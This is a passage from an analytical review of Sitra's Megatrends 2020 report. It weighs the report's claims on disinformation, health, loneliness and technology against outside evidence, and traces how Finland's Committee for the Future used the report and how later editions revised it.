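The other mechanism is confusion. Dufva argues that as people came to trust claims on social media less, those who spread false information changed their aim from persuading people to raising doubts about all information and drawing the discussion elsewhere, which requires no clear ideology. Dufva changes the proverb "knowledge is power" to "confusion is power" to describe this. After a disaster, for instance, someone might post five incompatible explanations in the hope that readers will give up on finding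 the true one.

Dufva also notes that responding is difficult because societies need to act more firmly against disinformation and hate speech online but also want to protect responsible free speech. The report does not propose where to draw the line.

To show that manipulation is spreading, Dufva cites the Oxford researchers Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard, who counted countries with organised social media manipulation campaigns. They found 28 in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019. They searched news reports, reviewed other research and consulted experts on individual countries for evidence that at least one government agency or political party was using social media to manipulate domestic opinion.

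The count is useful evidence that governments and parties in many countries had taken up these methods. But it includes each country only once, whether one party hired a few people to post under false names or the state employed thousands. Some of the increase reflects better detection, as Bradshaw and Howard acknowledged, because journalists and researchers had learned what to look for. Above all, the count does not measure how many people saw the messages, believed them or voted differently afterwards.

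To measure a campaign's effect on voters, researchers need to know who saw it and how those people's views and votes compared with those of similar people who did not. Gregory Eady and colleagues came closer to this in a 2023 *Nature Communications* study of a Russian influence campaign during the 2016 US presidential election. They combined survey answers from American Twitter users with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covers one campaign on one platform and does not test whether years of contradictory claims make people distrust everything, so it weakens the claim that such campaigns persuade voters more than the claim that they confuse them.

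A chart in the same chapter shows an index of trust in institutions by the communications firm Edelman for 23 markets. Among highly educated people who follow current affairs, trust rose from 54 points in 2012 to 65 in 2019, and among everyone else from 45 to 49. The gap between the groups nearly doubled, which supports Dufva's concern about division. But trust did not collapse while the number of countries on the Oxford list was growing.

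### Health, inequality and loneliness

The report's discussion of wellbeing raises good questions about access but offers little evidence about effects. Wearable devices and more data allow more personal and preventive care, and Dufva writes that editing genes or the body's microbes could radically extend healthy life. There is room for improvement, since the population chapter puts life expectancy for Finnish girls born in 2018 at 84 years but estimates only 57 healthy years for women. For boys and men the figures are 79 and 59. Dufva gives no estimate of how much the new treatments could add, and says that exercise and a healthy diet are still the most effective way to lengthen healthy life.

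Dufva asks who will be able to get the new treatments and what will happen to people who refuse them. The question of access has become more pressing. When American regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing in 2023, for sickle cell disease, its list price was 2.2 million dollars per patient. The question of refusal is less familiar, but it could arise if an insurer rewarded customers for wearing a health tracker, because those who declined would in effect pay more for their privacy.

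Inequality also arises as more ordinary services move to smart devices. Dufva sees new divisions in who has access to the technology and who can use it. People also differ in whether they can influence its development. Ease of use matters especially for older people, and Dufva concludes that no single solution suits everyone because age groups use technology so differently. The chapter cites a report on digital inclusion by the think tank Demos Helsinki but gives no figures on how many people have difficulty. Age is also only a rough guide, since a retired engineer may manage an online tax form more easily than a young person who reads poorly.

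Dufva warns that dependence on complex systems makes society more vulnerable. This is plausible, since a network failure that stops electronic prescriptions would affect skilled users too. The report's list of tensions also includes the claim that dependence on technology may reduce wellbeing, but the report does not explain how, and people who depend on a hearing aid or a pacemaker can be much better off for it.

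The report's claims about loneliness and attention are the least supported. Dufva expands on the metatrend about connection and loneliness by saying that people's connections have become poorer as they multiplied, and that "likes" become a measure of self-worth. In the population chapter, Dufva says that easy access to information and competition for attention have reduced people's ability to concentrate, and lists the flood of information among the causes of young people's mental health problems. Dufva states all this as fact, yet the source lists contain no study of loneliness, attention or social media use.

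*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) is a later review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It found mostly small effects and weak associations, and concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee described harms such as harassment and lost sleep, and benefits such as contact with friends and support for young people who feel isolated. Harms and benefits can cancel out in an average, so a weak overall association is compatible with serious harm to some teenagers. Dufva's account of more connections and more loneliness may describe those teenagers well, but the evidence does not support applying it to people in general.

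## How the report was used, criticised and revised

### Evidence of use

In the foreword to Megatrends 2020, Katri Vataja names schools, companies, associations and decision-makers among the users of Sitra's megatrends. Dufva adds that people have used the material for studying, strategy work and writing scenarios. The most popular part was a pack of cards. The 2020 version has about fifty trends and tensions for a group to lay out and discuss.

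Dufva also quotes *Tulevaisuuksien tekijä* ("Maker of futures"), an evaluation of Sitra's work. The evaluators found that a fairly wide range of organisations had adopted the megatrends in their strategy and planning, and credited Sitra with being among the first to raise subjects such as the circular economy and the sharing economy. The evaluation is stronger evidence than a foreword, but it concerns earlier editions because the evaluators finished before the 2020 report came out.

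In May 2021, Rowley presented megatrends at a workshop, and the slides, *Tulevaisuusajattelu ja megatrendit* (Rowley, 2021), are on Aalto University's website. In the first half, Rowley introduced futures thinking, including the difference between possible, probable and desirable futures, and told participants that they did not need to be experts. The second half dealt with megatrends and tensions in society, which the 2020 report also pairs. Rowley worked for Sitra, so the slides are evidence of Sitra's outreach, but not of what the participants did afterwards. A copy of the 2020 report in Finnish is also on EPALE, the European Commission's website for people who work in adult education. Someone evidently thought it useful for teaching, though this does not prove that anyone built a course on it.

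Influence on ministries and municipalities is harder to establish. Ahvenharju, Pouru-Mikkola and colleagues (2021), in *Tulevaisuustiedon lähteillä*, explain that foresight can affect thousands of companies and public bodies in scattered ways, but that rather few foresight reports have had identifiable direct effects. Most of the benefit comes indirectly, as people take part in foresight exercises and get better at them. For example, a town's officials might use Sitra's cards and then write a strategy that doesn't mention them. Ministries may also have had little capacity to use the report. Drawing on a 2020 study of Finnish foresight, Ahvenharju and colleagues write that ministries often do foresight with very few resources and weak skills, at the margins of the organisation.

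Press coverage of the technology chapter is hard to document, including any by Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, or *Helsingin Sanomat*, the country's largest daily newspaper, so it cannot be used as evidence that the chapter reached a wide public.

### The Committee for the Future's analysis

The report's best-documented use is in Parliament. The Committee for the Future commissioned Ahvenharju and colleagues' study from the University of Turku in spring 2020, a few weeks after the government declared a state of emergency over the coronavirus. The committee wanted to know which foresight reports Finnish decision-makers should follow, what those reports emphasised, and how well they had anticipated recent shocks.

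The researchers collected 94 general foresight reports, Finnish and foreign, and chose 20 for closer study. Only four of the 20 were from Finland, and Dufva wrote two of them, Megatrends 2020 and a 2019 report on weak signals. One of the researchers, Toni Ahlqvist, was Dufva's thesis adviser.

The selection shows that the researchers considered the report a key Finnish source. They used it to help compile a catalogue of 430 trends, weak signals and possible shocks, sorted under 37 keywords, rather than assessing it on its own. Technology featured prominently, with 40 entries on technological development and another 30 on its ethical questions.

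The catalogue left out much of the technology chapter's argument. The researchers took their entries mainly from headings, lists, charts and tables, and left out the running text of every report except the one on weak signals. The catalogue includes the megatrend itself, programmed organisms, cheaper renewable energy and the next wave of digitalisation. But its list of technological phenomena omits the chapter's central prediction, that AI applications will spread, as well as the tensions, including who gets to decide on technology. None of the 30 entries on ethical questions comes from Megatrends 2020. A member of Parliament who read only this list would have thought the report more technical and less political than it is.

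The catalogue also shows that two reports, one of them from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, listed the development of general AI as a possible shock. Dufva's report on weak signals had an entry on the unintended consequences of AI. So Dufva and others knew of these concerns in 2019, and the technology chapter left them out partly because the work was divided between two publications.

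To test how well foresight had worked, the researchers searched the 20 reports for anything resembling two events of 2020, the pandemic and the theft of patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. Criminals published some of those records online. Nine entries in the catalogue concern a pandemic or a similar health threat, and five concern comparable data breaches or cyberattacks, but none of these entries comes from Megatrends 2020.

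This counts against the report only a little, since megatrends are not meant to cover surprises. The technology chapter does mention preparing for cybercrime, but in the text under a heading, where the researchers' method could easily miss it. An entry on pandemics might not have helped either. Finland's national risk assessment had covered the threat at length, but the pandemic still took Finnish society by surprise, as Ahvenharju and colleagues observe. They note that even a phenomenon many forecasters mention can get lost when there are 430 to consider.

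The researchers also asked members of Parliament, futures researchers and foresight specialists which developments Finnish decision-makers had failed to anticipate properly. The 75 respondents named 277 developments. Challenges to democracy received the most mentions, more than 10%, but made up only about 3% of the catalogue. Technological development received more than 6% of the mentions and made up about 9% of the catalogue. By this measure, Dufva's report, which gave power and democracy their own chapter, was closer to what Finnish users wanted than the typical report was. The survey was small, though, and respondents could have named a subject either because foresight had neglected it or because politicians had ignored the foresight.

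The committee concluded that there was plenty of foresight and that the problem was using it. It proposed compiling a public summary at least once in each parliamentary term, in time for the next government's programme. One respondent had asked more bitterly what use there was for a professional who kept repeating facts about climate change to people who did not listen.

### Does technology drive society?

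Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Sitra's *Megatrendit 2016* (2016) was open to the criticism that it took this view because of its heading about technology changing everything. According to its foreword, it also dealt with each megatrend separately, although they were strongly linked. This separation makes it easier to picture technology as an outside force.

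Finnish futures researchers were aware of the problem. Ahlqvist (2019), in the study that gave Dufva the dialectical framework, discussed technology and politics in the same chapter as dialectics. Ahvenharju and colleagues later described several habits that lead forecasters astray. They were writing about foresight in general, and did not single out Sitra:

- Forecasters assume that a new technology simply replaces the old one, when the two usually exist side by side for a long time.
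- They assume that people will adopt a technology without difficulty and that its effects on society will follow directly.
- They foresee the technology but not the change in habits. The tools for remote work had existed for years, but most people started using them only when the pandemic forced them to.
- They expect people to use a new technology like the one they already know. Many experts thought personal computers would work like centrally controlled mainframes, and did not foresee networks.

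Dufva avoids the first three criticisms fairly well. In the technology chapter, indoor farms supplement ordinary fields rather than replace them, and changed habits matter more than devices. The fourth criticism is stronger, because the chapter forecast ever more task-specific algorithms, extending the AI of 2019 into the future.

The report also counters determinism directly with five pieces of advice on using megatrends. The first is to avoid "all or nothing" thinking by setting each trend against a countertrend and looking at the tension between them. Dufva points out that urbanisation does not mean that everyone will live in a city, and automation does not mean that robots will take all the jobs or that no new ones will appear. The second is to challenge assumptions, such as the idea that old age itself will stay the same as the population ages, preferably by talking to people who see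 things differently. The other three are to look at weak signals as well, to think about what a change would mean in one's own daily life, and to keep hope.

This is good advice, and most of the report follows it, but the technology chapter does not fully apply it to AI. Dufva writes that people can influence where technology is heading, yet states as a fact that AI will permeate society. The chapter's four tensions concern who decides, whether countries and companies cooperate, whether technology helps or harms, and who gets left behind. All four assume that the technology will come into use. Although the chapter considers people who refuse a medical treatment, it does not consider that a whole society might refuse a technology.

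Another report in the committee's sample, *iKnow Policy Alerts*, did cover this. It came from an EU research project in 2011 and described people abandoning the internet of things altogether after losing trust in its privacy. That has not happened, but a more limited refusal is realistic. Since February 2025, EU law has banned most AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work. The spread of AI was a safe prediction overall, but it was less certain for some uses than for others, and including such a countertrend would have fitted Dufva's own method.

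### Kyyrö's analysis of the 2023 edition

The most detailed academic criticism concerns the next edition, Megatrends 2023. *Meanings of a Sustainable Future and the Role of Technology*, a master's thesis at Aalto University (Kyyrö, 2025), examines how that report gives meaning to a sustainable future and to technology. Kyyrö used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some values and actions seem natural and pushes others aside. Kyyrö also drew on posthumanism, which questions putting humans at the centre, and so looked for the roles of other species as well.

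Kyyrö starts from a dispute between weak and strong views of sustainability. In the weak view, society improves gradually within its present system, mostly by replacing old technology with better, while in the strong view the system has to change, along with people's attitudes and behaviour.

Kyyrö's thesis identifies four discourses, or ways of talking about the future, in the 2023 edition. Kyyrö found that technological development and human intelligence appear in them both as inevitable opportunities and as possible threats. The proposed solutions are economic and political reforms, technical fixes and changes in behaviour, mainly within existing systems. Other species and non-technological solutions play only a small part.

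Kyyrö did not analyse the 2020 edition, but its text can be compared with the same four categories.

| Discourse | What fits it in the 2020 text | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness for Difficulties | Society must learn to recover from extreme weather and technological surprises | Tensions are also openings for change |
| Hope from Action | Present choices shape the future, and readers should keep hope | People must give up the old hope that the world will stay as it is |
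| Future in Human Cognitive Control | People should train their ability to imagine other futures | Emotions matter, and people do not calmly make sensible decisions once they have enough information |
| Reformist Transformation | Tax changes, fewer harmful subsidies, a circular economy | A change of culture, and an economy whose aim is to improve the environment |

The first two fit the 2020 report well, but the third fits only partly, because Dufva criticises the idea of the rational citizen in the passage on emotions.

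The last row matters most for the dispute about sustainability. In the essays, Dufva is closer to the strong version, writing that new ways of thinking may be even more important than new structures. The practical examples are closer to the weak version. One boxed example describes social impact bonds, in which private investors pay for a welfare service and the public sector repays them only if the service gets results. These bonds change how the public sector buys services but leave the economic system much as it was. A reader could therefore reasonably conclude that the 2020 report proposes cautious means for its radical aims.

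Kyyrö's findings about technology also apply to the 2020 report. It includes a tension called "technology as an opportunity vs. a threat", and its certainty about AI resembles the inevitability that Kyyrö describes. The point about other species needs more qualification. The 2020 report makes the loss of biodiversity part of its central megatrend, and Dufva welcomes ways of thinking that see humans as part of nature. In the technology chapter, though, other living things appear mostly as means of production, such as blue-green algae that make fuel.

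The thesis is a careful interpretation of one document, and another reader might group the same passages differently. Kyyrö also states that the aim was not to show how such language changes policy. The thesis therefore provides evidence of what Sitra presents as normal or desirable, but little evidence of whether the report persuaded anyone.

### Technology in the 2023 and 2026 editions

Dufva and Sanna Rekola wrote the 2023 edition, which came out in January, after the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with a subtitle about understanding a time of surprises. It still had five megatrends, recognisably about nature, people, power, technology and the economy. Dufva and Rekola replaced the image of technology merging into everything with a new heading, *Kilpailu digivallasta kiihtyy* ("Competition for digital power is speeding up").

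The new heading's focus on competition gives more prominence to the question of who decides, which the 2020 chapter had left to its second half and its list of tensions. The heading also says less about how technology affects ordinary life, which had been the main point of the 2020 heading. ChatGPT had appeared only two months before the change, which left little time to take account of it.

In the 2020 report, AI was only one of seven trends under technology. Dufva, Kiiski-Kataja and Lähdemäki-Pekkinen give it a much larger role in the 2026 edition. They write that it is transforming the foundations of society and call for a new social contract, meaning a shared understanding of what citizens, the state and others owe one another.

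The call for a social contract is new as a slogan, but some of the ideas behind it were already in the 2020 report. In the chapter on the economy, Dufva wrote that it was unclear how work and income would arise and be shared in future, and that this question should be central to political thinking about the future. Dufva attributed the uncertainty to both technology and the transition to a sustainable society. If AI can do a large share of the work people are paid for, the question becomes more urgent, because most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages.

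The 2026 edition is ambiguous about technological determinism. Its statement about AI resembles the 2016 heading, in that both present technology as acting on society. But people have to negotiate a social contract, which leaves them more to decide than adapting to machines would. A contract that only shares out the gains and losses from AI would give people a say in the technology's consequences. To answer the 2020 question of who decides on technology, it would also have to cover which systems companies may build and where others may use them.

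Reaction to the 2026 edition in the Finnish press is as hard to document as it was in 2020. Pillot de Chenecey interviewed Dufva about the edition in *Mikko Dufva 'Megatrends 2026'*, an episode of the podcast *The New Abnormal*. The interview gave the edition publicity but was not an independent review.
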